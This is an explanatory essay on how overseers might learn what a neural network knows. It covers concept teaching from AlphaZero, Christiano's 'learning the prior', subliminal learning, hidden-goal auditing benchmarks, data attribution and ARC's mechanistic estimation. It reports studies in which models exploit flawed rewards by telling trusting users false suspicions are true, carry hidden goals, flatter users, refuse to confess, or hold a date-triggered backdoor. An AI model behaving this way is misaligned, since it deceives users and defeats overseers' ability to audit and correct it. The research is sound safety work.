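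A set of weights can satisfy this condition without representing anything useful, so Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach each candidate to another network. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly displayed the candidate concept, and checked whether it then chose the full version's moves more often in other such positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder as not new, judging by how well patterns from human games could account for them. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates survived both tests.

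Four grandmasters tried to solve chess puzzles based on some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four players' scores rose: from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. The solutions failed to teach one of the concepts. Each player attempted only about a dozen puzzles before and after studying the solutions, so the smallest improvement amounts to roughly one more correct answer. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

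The grandmasters learned from examples and did not need a step-by-step argument or even a name for each concept. This suggests that an overseer may sometimes learn how a network judges a situation without translating it into familiar terms. But the grandmasters were among the world's leading chess experts, and they worked from the same board and rules as AlphaZero. An overseer who knows less about the subject, or who doesn't know what the network's inputs represent, would find this harder.

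Many of the 97.6 per cent of candidates that failed may not have been concepts at all, so the failure rate doesn't show that this share of AlphaZero's knowledge is impossible to teach. Others may have been real concepts that the weaker network couldn't learn. Those would be most like Christiano's alien reasoning, and the selection would have removed them before any human saw them.

The grandmasters' scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero. In chess, that agreement is a good sign of understanding, because AlphaZero's judgments win games. An overseer could learn the same way from a network that judges whether computer designs are secure. If the network consistently overlooked one kind of backdoor, the overseer might learn to overlook it too.

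## What does seeing the training data add?

An overseer who learns only from a network's judgments may pick up its mistakes along with its knowledge. With the training data, they could study the past cases and reach their own conclusions. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano writes that an overseer who sees the data "may be able to arrive at similarly accurate views". All the network's evidence about the world comes from those cases, so the overseer has the same evidence.

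An overseer who sees the training data can still draw different conclusions from it than the network does. When a reader suggested solving informed oversight by showing the overseer past training data, Christiano replied that this access is a reason the task "isn't obviously impossible", but that the problem remains. He saw no guarantee that the overseer's explicit methods would capture everything the network learns from the data. The data may also contain billions of cases, and a person only has time to read a few pages.

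### A text that explains the data

In 2020 Christiano proposed learning the prior as a way around this. The inductive bias of ordinary training acts as a prior, and it depends on technical details such as which networks the procedure can find most easily. Christiano says the resulting network's beliefs are nowhere near those a person would ideally hold after learning from the same data. This does little harm until the data distribution shifts.

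His alternative is to search for a text, Z, that would help a person forecast the past cases. It might contain background assumptions, methods for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. The best text is the one that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the probability a person gives the text Z before seeing the data. Each past case consists of a question x and its known answer y, and f(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts Z would give to y. The sum runs over all past cases. No person could judge every case under every candidate text, so f is a network trained to predict what the person would say. The people who train it need to think about only one case at a time.

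This is Bayes' rule written with logarithms, which turn the product of the prior and the likelihoods into a sum. With natural logarithms, the score is in units called nats. Suppose people judge one text about floods to be a tenth as plausible as another, which lowers its score by 2.3 nats relative to the other. On 200 past floods, it improves the forecasts by an average of 0.05 nats each, about the difference between giving the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and giving it 63 per cent. The total gain is 10 nats, so the less plausible text finishes 7.7 nats ahead, which means odds of about 2,200 to 1 in its favour. At that average gain, the other text would still score higher after 46 floods or fewer.

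When the data can't separate two texts, the choice between them depends on the person's prior. Barnes gives an example in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). Every husky in a set of old photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or that a husky is any picture with many white pixels in its lower half. If a person considers the white-pixel rule a thousand times less plausible, its log prior is 6.9 nats lower, and the old photographs can't offset that difference because both rules fit them.

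People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and another network learns to imitate their labels. That network faces no distribution shift, because it trains on the same kind of photograph it will later label.

Wei Dai asked whether a predictor is right in general or only where someone can check. "Learning the prior" would settle this question using a person's sense of what is plausible, instead of leaving the answer to chance in training. But if everyone who judges the texts shares a prejudice, nothing would correct it where the data provide no evidence.

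### Finding the text and reading it

Training works on a network because its parameters are numbers, so the procedure can calculate which small change to each one would improve the score. Words can't change by small amounts, so nobody can improve a text in quite the same way. Christiano suggested having people write and alter candidate texts, then training a model to imitate them and search faster than they could. He conceded that finding a good text might still be much harder than training a network directly.

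A person given the best text might still forecast worse than a network trained on the data, or than someone who had practised on the past cases for years. Christiano proposes replacing the lone reader with a debate, or with the kind of assisted reasoning that HCH idealises. Z could then be a whole library. Two AI debaters would argue about what to predict if everything in it were true, citing a few passages at a time, and the judge would never read most of it. But the scheme would then depend on debate working well, and a debater who could hide a flaw in a long argument would undermine it.

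The library might be many times larger than the network, too large for anyone to write down. Christiano first proposed having another model produce any passage of it on request. He later became less optimistic about this kind of compression and came to think that Z would have to reflect the structure of the network whose knowledge it was meant to capture.

Barnes considers a version in which Z is a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A person who trusts the notes can label a photograph by running the network and seeing which annotated neurons respond. The notes can be far shorter than a text that explains how to recognise an ear. A blind person labelling photographs from such a text would have to calculate the position of every edge from the individual pixels. With the annotated network, they would need to know only that it had detected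 pointed ears and a fluffy coat.

The notes could be false. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the old photographs. The prior is supposed to rule out false labels, because a person can look at how the parts connect. If the supposed husky detector responds whenever the snow detector does, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, the label is implausible. This works for dogs because people know what dogs look like. Barnes is much less sure how anyone would judge notes on a protein-folding network, and calls the whole idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

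Another worry is that knowledge could end up in f, where nobody can read it. Christiano replies that knowledge about the world beyond what f's human model contains wouldn't improve f's predictions, since its only task is to predict what a person who accepted Z would say.

Christiano had no such answer to the problem of rare failures. One reader imagined training a network on some human answers and then using it for ten times as many questions. With 1,000 training answers and 10,000 later questions, a network that gives a catastrophic answer once in 10,000 times has a 90 per cent chance of giving none in training and a 63 per cent chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only average quality, and that something else must deal with failures too rare to appear in training. He thought the scheme still helps, because without it the overseer may not know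 enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Training that has to write down what it learns

Researchers haven't yet carried out the full proposal, but some have made AI systems store what they learn as text. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares two ways of improving a language model's performance. One is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to earn a higher reward. The other, GEPA, rewrites the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, without changing its parameters. GEPA tries the current instructions on many examples, shows the responses and rewards to a second language model, and asks it for better instructions. It repeats this process and keeps the instructions that perform best.

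Biddulph and Carroll gave both methods deliberately flawed rewards to test whether an overseer could tell when a model had learned to exploit the flaws. In one task, simulated users described far-fetched suspicions. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had a history of following AI advice uncritically and correcting those who were sceptical. GEPA produced instructions to check the user's history, then tell trusting users that their suspicions were true and sceptical users that they were mistaken. When the researchers deleted these instructions, the behaviour stopped. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in their written reasoning that they were treating the two groups differently.

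The text was incomplete. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, so some of what a model learns in training may be hard to put into words. The instructions also needn't mention anything the model was already inclined to do. In a few cases, some bad behaviour remained after the deletions because innocent-looking advice, such as to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", tended to make the model endorse users' suspicions.

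This was also an easier test than Christiano's. A language model both wrote the text and acted on it, no person judged how plausible the text was, and a prompt of a page or two is far smaller than a library. Still, the shortfall in reward is the kind of loss he expected scrupulous developers to incur.

### Facts that no document states

A network can learn a fact that appears in none of its training documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements, each giving the distance or direction between a well-known city and one of five places with names such as "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of the place it was paired with, so no single statement came close to identifying that place. When asked which country City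 50337 was in and what people commonly eat there, the model answered correctly much more often than chance, because it had inferred that the place was Paris.

In another task, each document gave the result of one toss of an imaginary coin. After training, the model could answer whether a coin was biased, which takes well over a hundred tosses to establish. The models tested, which dated from 2024, were unreliable, particularly the weaker ones on complicated tasks.

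An overseer with all the documents could also find Paris by drawing a circle on a globe for each distance and seeing where the circles cross, but they would have to realise that those documents belonged together. An overseer who checked the documents one by one for anything the network shouldn't know would find nothing to remove.

Treutlein and colleagues also showed GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents and asked it the same questions without training it on them. It did worse on every task than the trained version, and it essentially failed on the cities and the coins. This gives some support to Christiano's warning that seeing the data may teach an overseer less than training on it teaches a network. But the comparison favored the trained model, which had about 5,000 documents for each city, and the untrained one had to answer at once, without working anything out in writing. An overseer would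 not have that second limit, and a person with an hour and a globe would have identified the cities better than either model.

The overseer also can't assume that the network believes what the documents say. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which studies how models use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples, describes experiments in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones. If two documents contradict each other, the network may have learned from hundreds of others which one is more reliable.

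### A preference hidden in numbers

With City 50337, the evidence was at least visible in the training data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where readers of the data see no evidence at all. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats, and had it continue random-looking sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the teacher's numbers. The student often came to prefer cats too. The same happened with more worrying traits, including a tendency to misbehave.

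*From Data to Behavior* (2026) reports that neither leading language models nor human readers can effectively spot such signals in training data. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) likewise warn in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that standard data checks would miss these signals.

The signal is there all the same, and a search of the kind Christiano proposed can find it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looked for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the numbers. In theory the best answer is the prompt that the teacher actually had. The average loss, a measure of how badly a prompt s predicts the data, splits into two parts:

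loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's responses + D(teacher's prompt ‖ s)

The entropy is the randomness that no prompt could predict, and it does not depend on s. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the responses under s differ from the teacher's. It is never negative and is zero when s is the teacher's own prompt.

A tiny difference is enough to identify the right explanation if there are plenty of data. For example, if loving cats made a model write the digit 7 in 12 per cent of places instead of 10, with the other digits equally common, each digit would provide on average only about 0.0021 nats of evidence for the right explanation. A reader wouldn't notice the difference, but 100,000 digits would provide about 210 nats.

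Finding the prompt is harder, because there are far too many texts to try. Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, first puts a list of adjustable numbers where the prompt would go and trains them to fit the data. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it scores 64 candidate sentences on 256 examples from the data and keeps the four best versions.

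They compared SALVE with other methods on number sequences from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five attempts for each animal.

| Prompt | Average loss (lower is better) | Attempts that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO, an earlier method of the same type | 0.449 | 7 of 20 |
| GBDA, which adjusts the words directly | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
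| None | 0.523 | – |
| OPRO, with GPT-5.4-mini proposing prompts | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

SALVE's prompts closed about three quarters of the gap between having no prompt and having the right one. In OPRO, GPT-5.4-mini wrote prompts after seeing examples from the data and the scores of earlier prompts, so OPRO is the closest of these methods to an overseer who reads the data and guesses. Its prompts were sensible instructions for continuing number sequences, and none mentioned an animal.

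The result for GBDA shows why Christiano's formula needs a prior. Its prompts were strings of nonsense, yet they fitted the data nearly as well as LARGO's. A search that optimizes only for fit may therefore return something that predicts well but from which the overseer learns nothing. Adding a penalty for unnatural text made GBDA's prompts more readable, but they fitted the data worse than no prompt at all and still didn't mention the animal.

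Hu and colleagues' search required the model as well as the numbers, so an overseer with only the numbers could not have run it. The theoretical result applies to the model that generated the numbers, and a different model might connect those digits with something else or with nothing.

### What the data could teach and what the network learned

SALVE also recovered the teacher's preference for an animal from the numbers used to train Llama students, even though those students showed almost no new preference for the animal after training. Hu and colleagues suspected that the usual training method was poorly suited to picking up the trait. The Llama students did acquire the preference when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the part of the network that turns words into vectors.

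Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the result can depend on a single setting, the rank used in LoRA. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a correction to add to them. The rank determines how complicated the correction can be. The researchers trained the model Qwen, with its standard system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, then asked Qwen about its favourite animal. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves 8.9 per cent of the time.

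| LoRA rank | Wolf answers with the standard prompt | Wolf answers with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

When trained using LoRA at rank 32, the model chose wolves half the time with the prompt from its training and about one time in eight without it. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on a trait. This fragility makes subliminal learning less worrying, but it also makes a network's beliefs harder to infer from its training data. An overseer who had only the data could not have told whether the model had come to prefer wolves, or in which conversations.

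The best text can also leave out something that the network learned. In a harder version of the experiment, Hu and colleagues gave the teacher its trait by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt. In about a third of the attempts, SALVE had a candidate text that named the animal but discarded it, often because a more general text fitted the numbers better. A prompt can't express everything that a change of parameters can, so the text misses some of the effect of training. Some texts also included invented details, such as one that correctly told a model to avoid saying anything negative about people but added that the model was very judgmental about carbohydrates.

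Hadley and Gultepe found that, for teachers altered in this internal way, the parameter changes that training on the numbers would produce correlate with the alteration made to the teacher. This might let an auditor detect the trait before anyone trains a student.

### Audits with and without the data

Several groups have tested whether auditors can find something that researchers have hidden in a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret goal and challenged teams of researchers to discover it. Human teams can attempt this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that attempted the same challenge repeatedly and could talk to the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data.

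Even with the training documents available, a single agent found the hidden goal in only 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fix on an early idea and stop considering others. When many worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that winning required tools for inspecting the model's internal activity and a search that finds training documents by their meaning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents may do worse on unfamiliar models.

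In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how often an AI investigator could find a model's hidden behaviour without access to its training data. They built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of raw text.

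The models, the behaviours and the rules for winning all differed, so these rates don't show that having the data is a disadvantage. The result suggests that training documents leave traces that an auditor can sometimes recover from the model. Some of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations that displayed it. With the text-continuation tool, the investigator succeeded on more than 80 per cent of attempts with the models trained on documents, but did only modestly better than before with those trained on conversations.

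*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) directly compares auditing from training data with auditing by questioning the models. An auditor shown only the training data scored 0.849 at telling harmful training from harmless, while one that could only question the models scored 0.563. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect auditor would score 1.

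In all these tests, someone had trained the behaviour into the network using a limited set of documents made for that purpose. If a network formed a mistaken belief from hints scattered across billions of pages, an auditor would have nothing so distinctive to search for.

### Tracing an answer to its examples

The auditor's search would be much easier if they could start from a suspicious answer and find the training examples that led to it. Researchers call this training data attribution. They usually define an example's influence as how the answer would have changed if the network had never seen that example. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explains that measuring this exactly is infeasible because it would require retraining the network for each example.

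Most modern methods estimate the change with influence functions, an idea from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. For a network trained on n examples, removing one of them changes the error on a question by roughly

(1/n) × g(question) · H⁻¹ g(example)

Each g is a gradient, which lists how quickly the error rises as each parameter increases. H, the Hessian, describes how those rates change as the parameters change, so its inverse converts an example's pull on the parameters into the distance the example has moved them.

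An influence function estimates how a model's predictions would change if an example were removed from its training data. For instance, a model with a single parameter, which always predicts the same number, will predict 5 if trained on the values 2, 4 and 9, because 5 is their average. Without the 9 it would predict 3, a fall of 2, but an influence function estimates a fall of 4/3. The estimate assumes that removing an example is a very small change, and here it removes a third of the data. With a thousand examples, the estimate would be wrong by only about 0.1 per cent. The difficulties with a large network are different. Its Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too big to calculate in full, and the network's error may not respond as regularly to changes in its parameters.

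According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers also estimate influence by tracking the network during training, or by retraining it on random portions of the data. They judge a method by whether it predicts how the retrained networks behave, or by whether it ranks documents known to state a fact above other documents when the network repeats that fact.

Influence estimates are useful but not dependable. *Under the Influence* (2026), which presents itself as the first systematic test of influence functions on the main training of language models, finds that the examples they pick out are relevant on average but don't always have the property the researchers were trying to trace. An example may score highly because it shares with the question some other feature that tends to occur alongside that property. How often this happens depends on the property,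 the size of the model and the method. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight. The doubts Søgaard raised about these methods in 2024 are therefore still partly justified.

The computation needed to trace a model's answers to its training data is another obstacle. *Traceprop* (2026) estimates that the preparation takes one or two extra passes through the whole training set, which is often more work than the fine-tuning itself. It proposes saving the necessary quantities when they are calculated during training, instead of discarding them as usual. This would help an overseer only if the developer had saved them. A more exact method called MAGIC needs a lot of computation to trace many answers separately, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*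 (2026) tries to reduce this by estimating many at once.

An approach that takes less computation is to score training passages by how closely they resemble the answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this for Steerling, a model designed so that people can understand it, and acknowledges that the scores don't come from the model's own computation. The scores can show an overseer where the data discuss a subject, but a passage may resemble an answer without having helped produce it.

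*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain why certain examples mattered. But if a student model has learned to love cats from random-looking numbers, even perfect attribution would return only lists of numbers. Deleting those lists and retraining might remove the preference, but an overseer would still need something like SALVE to find out what the model had learned from them.

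## Can the reasons for a network's accuracy be found automatically?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano now directs, wants a program to work out what a network has learned. ARC is looking for explanations of a network's behaviour that an algorithm can use, even though they might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to understand. The overseer would give the program such an explanation and ask how often the network will be right on a certain kind of case, or how often it will do something disastrous.

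### Finding a reason instead of inferring one

People usually estimate how often a network is right by running it on a random sample of cases. The Alignment Research Center's alternative, mechanistic estimation, is to deduce this rate from the network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that sampling lets people infer that there is some reason for a network's behaviour, but only mechanistic estimation involves finding it.

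Suppose a network takes a string of n bits, so it has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a rough first analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Somebody then tries a hundred inputs, and the network outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would give 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 if n is 20. It counts the hundred checked outputs and keeps the initial estimate of 0 for all the others, because nothing it has found in the network's structure connects them to the hundred.

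If the network does always output 1, the sampler is right and the mechanistic estimator is badly wrong. ARC accepts this, but believes that a short explanation for the constant output would then exist, and lets the estimator answer 1 only after receiving it. This strictness is meant for networks that behave well on every input anyone checks and badly on others, a problem that an accuracy record can't reveal. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Michael Winer, one of its researchers, gives a rule of thumb in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't examined is like behaviour you have. The rule also applies to the network's parts, so an estimator can't conclude that two neurons rise and fall together just because they did so on a hundred inputs.

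A small circuit shows how an explanation can improve an estimate. The circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and each input is independently 1 half the time. An estimator that treats the two conditions as independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1. Given the explanation that both conditions use x₂, the estimator can correct its answer without running the circuit.

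The possible savings are largest for rare events. In ARC's example, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out, but three million runs are roughly enough to estimate the three conditions separately. (That is a bare minimum, since a million runs would contain one occurrence on average. A hundred million runs for each condition would give the final answer to within about 17 per cent.)

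This estimate holds only if the three conditions are independent. If a single hidden trigger, such as a password, brings about all three, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher. Estimating each condition separately would give the same three numbers in both cases, so only the explanation can distinguish them.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC stated a conjecture about how good such explanations can be, the matching sampling principle. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every setting θ of the network's parameters there should be an explanation π, that together meet four conditions for any tolerance ε:

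- The explanation is no longer than some fixed multiple of the network's own size.
- The estimator takes no longer than some fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error match what sampling achieves. With ε at 0.01, a sampler runs the network 10,000 times. If the output is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the sampler's estimate is typically off by half a percentage point. The mechanistic estimator must do at least as well with a similar amount of computation.

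This first version has a loophole. The explanation could consist of the sentence "the average output is 0.37", which is short and accurate but explains nothing. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and draws the context at random after the explanation is fixed. The error condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

M(c, x) is the network's output and G is the estimate. E_c and E_x are averages over contexts and over remainders, and Var_x is the variance over remainders. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ averages to estimate. An explanation of the permitted length is far too short to list them, so it has to contain something that helps estimate all of them. The condition only has to hold on average over contexts, because a particular context could encode a complicated program that an explanation written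 beforehand would contain nothing about.

ARC asks only that the estimator do as well as sampling, because some of what a network does may have no structure to exploit. One of its examples is a circuit that ignores all but ten of its 100 input bits and behaves like a coin toss on each of the 1,024 settings of those ten. An estimator that knows which bits matter and can run the circuit 512 times can check half the settings and guess 50 per cent for the rest. Its answer will typically be off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a sampler with the same number of runs. ARC expects a much larger advantage over sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

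An overseer can't use an explanation without finding it, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version of the principle. According to this version, every training procedure has a corresponding explaining procedure that builds up the explanation while the network trains and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC would consider it a minor drawback if this doubled the computation needed for training. The explaining procedure has access to everything that goes into training, including the random choices, so it has much more information than an overseer who has only the data.

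Winer thinks that watching a network's training is probably necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from the finished code than from its inputs and outputs. If somebody did this to a network, studying its parameters would be hopeless, but a record of how it was made might still show what it does. Hubinger's lookup table also had to be interpreted together with the process that produced it.

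The estimator doesn't check that the explanation is true. ARC considered requiring this, but checking would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, which is a factor of a billion for a network with a billion parameters. The overseer would instead have to trust the explaining procedure, based on a proof that it gives accurate results on average.

### Networks that have learned nothing

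ARC's clearest success so far concerns untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with several layers of n neurons each. Each neuron adds up the previous layer's outputs with random weights and replaces a negative total with zero. The task is to estimate the network's average output over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

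Calculus gives a single neuron's average output directly. If the neuron's total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. In later layers the totals no longer follow a bell curve exactly, and the neurons' outputs are related to one another. Wu and colleagues describe this with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure departures from it. The program calculates each layer's cumulants, up to some maximum order K, from those of the layer before, without running the network on any inputs.

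Wu and colleagues proved that, for a network of fixed depth, the time this takes grows as n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The wider the network, the greater the advantage. (The proof assumes that ε is small enough and that each neuron applies a polynomial to its total, but the experiments worked with the usual rule as well.) In networks 256 neurons wide, the advantage depended heavily on the number of layers:

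| Hidden layers | Best versions of the method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | better by a factor of about 1,000 |
| 4 | better by a factor of about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | worse once the program tracks fourth-order cumulants |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the method often takes longer to run than sampling because ARC has not seriously tried to optimise the code.

The method had a larger advantage with rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that each output became 1 only when a neuron's total exceeded 3, and estimated how often that happened. With about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with an error below 30 per cent. Sampling with 5,695 runs would give an estimate of zero 99 per cent of the time, because the event would not occur in any of them.

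Depth remains a problem. In 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, which runs programming contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The final round, which closed to entries on 17 October, used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One contestant reported in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) that averaging a mechanistic estimate with a sampling estimate, weighted three to one, did better than using either alone. That is sensible in a contest, but the sampling estimate again assumes that unseen cases resemble the seen ones.

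A random network also has no learned structure, so the explanation π in these experiments was empty. The experiments show that an estimator can beat sampling when there is nothing to explain, but they didn't test whether anyone can find an explanation of learned structure.

### A network with 432 parameters

The Alignment Research Center's post about the same work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the programme to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case. The inductive step, which is still missing, would update the explanation each time training adjusts the parameters. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones, because there are too many to track them all. A single layer of 256 neurons has about 180 million fourth-order cumulants.

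To see how far researchers are from explaining trained networks, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a collection of very small ones, described in *AlgZoo*. ARC has worked longest on the networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Has ARC explained it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | yes |
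| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | no |

The smallest network receives two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and must pick the smaller. Its choice depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where the coefficients a₀ and a₁ vary between regions of the plane of possible inputs. In four of the six regions, the sizes of the coefficients ensure the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network gets the answer wrong when the two numbers are almost the same. These inputs form a thin wedge covering 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or about 1 in 13,000. A few lines of arithmetic therefore give an error rate that would take tens of thousands of runs to estimate by sampling.

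ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete, using a method it calls surprise accounting. Every yes-or-no check that has to come out a particular way adds one bit of surprise. For the smallest network, the signs and sizes of the parameters account for 14 bits, comparisons of coefficients in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22, which makes 40 in total. ARC thinks it plausible that training had to put about 40 bits of selection into the network to make it work, in which case the explanation would be complete.

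Checking region by region is not feasible in larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. In the 432-parameter network, the researchers worked out what several neurons do. Some track the largest number so far, leaving out one particular number. This helps to find the second largest number, which becomes the largest when the actual largest is left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons are too densely connected to understand in this way, and small errors in the approximations add up. Although the researchers could explain a good deal about how the network works, they could not derive its accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC would regard any method that matched sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

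One idea is to treat a trained network as a typical member of some more structured family, and to describe that family in the explanation. Winer's example is AlphaZero. A short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random choices would determine every parameter, but running it would mean repeating the whole training. The explanation might therefore have to include a series of longer programs that run faster. Winer says that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. His June overview was still the newest research post on ARC's website in November 2026.

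### Predicting when accuracy will fail

An overseer already has a good estimate of a network's accuracy on its training data, because the record gives it. The reason to derive the same figure mechanistically is that the derivation shows what the accuracy depends on. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If its answers are right 95 per cent of the time before then and 50 per cent afterwards, its accuracy on any set of cases is

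P(before 2032) × 0.95 + P(2032 or later) × 0.50

All the training cases come from before 2032, so the network scores 95 per cent on them. A mechanistic derivation of that score has to follow the calculation that produces the network's answers, rather than assume that the network will go on answering as before. The calculation includes a test of the date, so the derivation has to use the fact that the training dates are all before 2032. The estimator can then repeat the derivation for other dates. If half the cases come from 2032 or later, it gives an accuracy of 72.5 per cent.

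This process would give the overseer a number, not a statement of what the network believes or wants. When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, Christiano answered that it would never include a statement that the program wasn't trying to win. But the estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't trying. An overseer might therefore know when to rely on a predictor whose reasoning is too alien for anyone to follow.

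The overseer still has to ask a question with a definite answer, such as how likely an investigation would be to find something terribly wrong. A capable enough network might arrange for the investigation to find nothing. ARC hopes that an estimator could also detect when a good result occurs for an unusual reason, but Winer writes that he can't begin to say how this would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

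### Christiano's two bets

According to Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), the plan's success depends mainly on two bets. The first is that everything computations do has a good explanation. For example, someone simulating billiard balls may be surprised to see them collect at one end of the table, but in essentially every such case people have eventually found out why. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a belief of this kind the no-coincidence principle. Christiano argues that a network with trillions of parameters differs from the billiard simulation only in its complexity, and he thinks the first bet is very likely to be right.

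The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians discover patterns by hand and have been able to explain them the same way. Training finds much more complicated patterns by adjusting parameters step by step, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include explaining networks trained on real-world data and answering questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

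The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. Mathematicians tend to pursue questions where they think they can find an explanation, but the patterns in a trained network aren't chosen for being easy to explain.

### Brute facts and missing explanations

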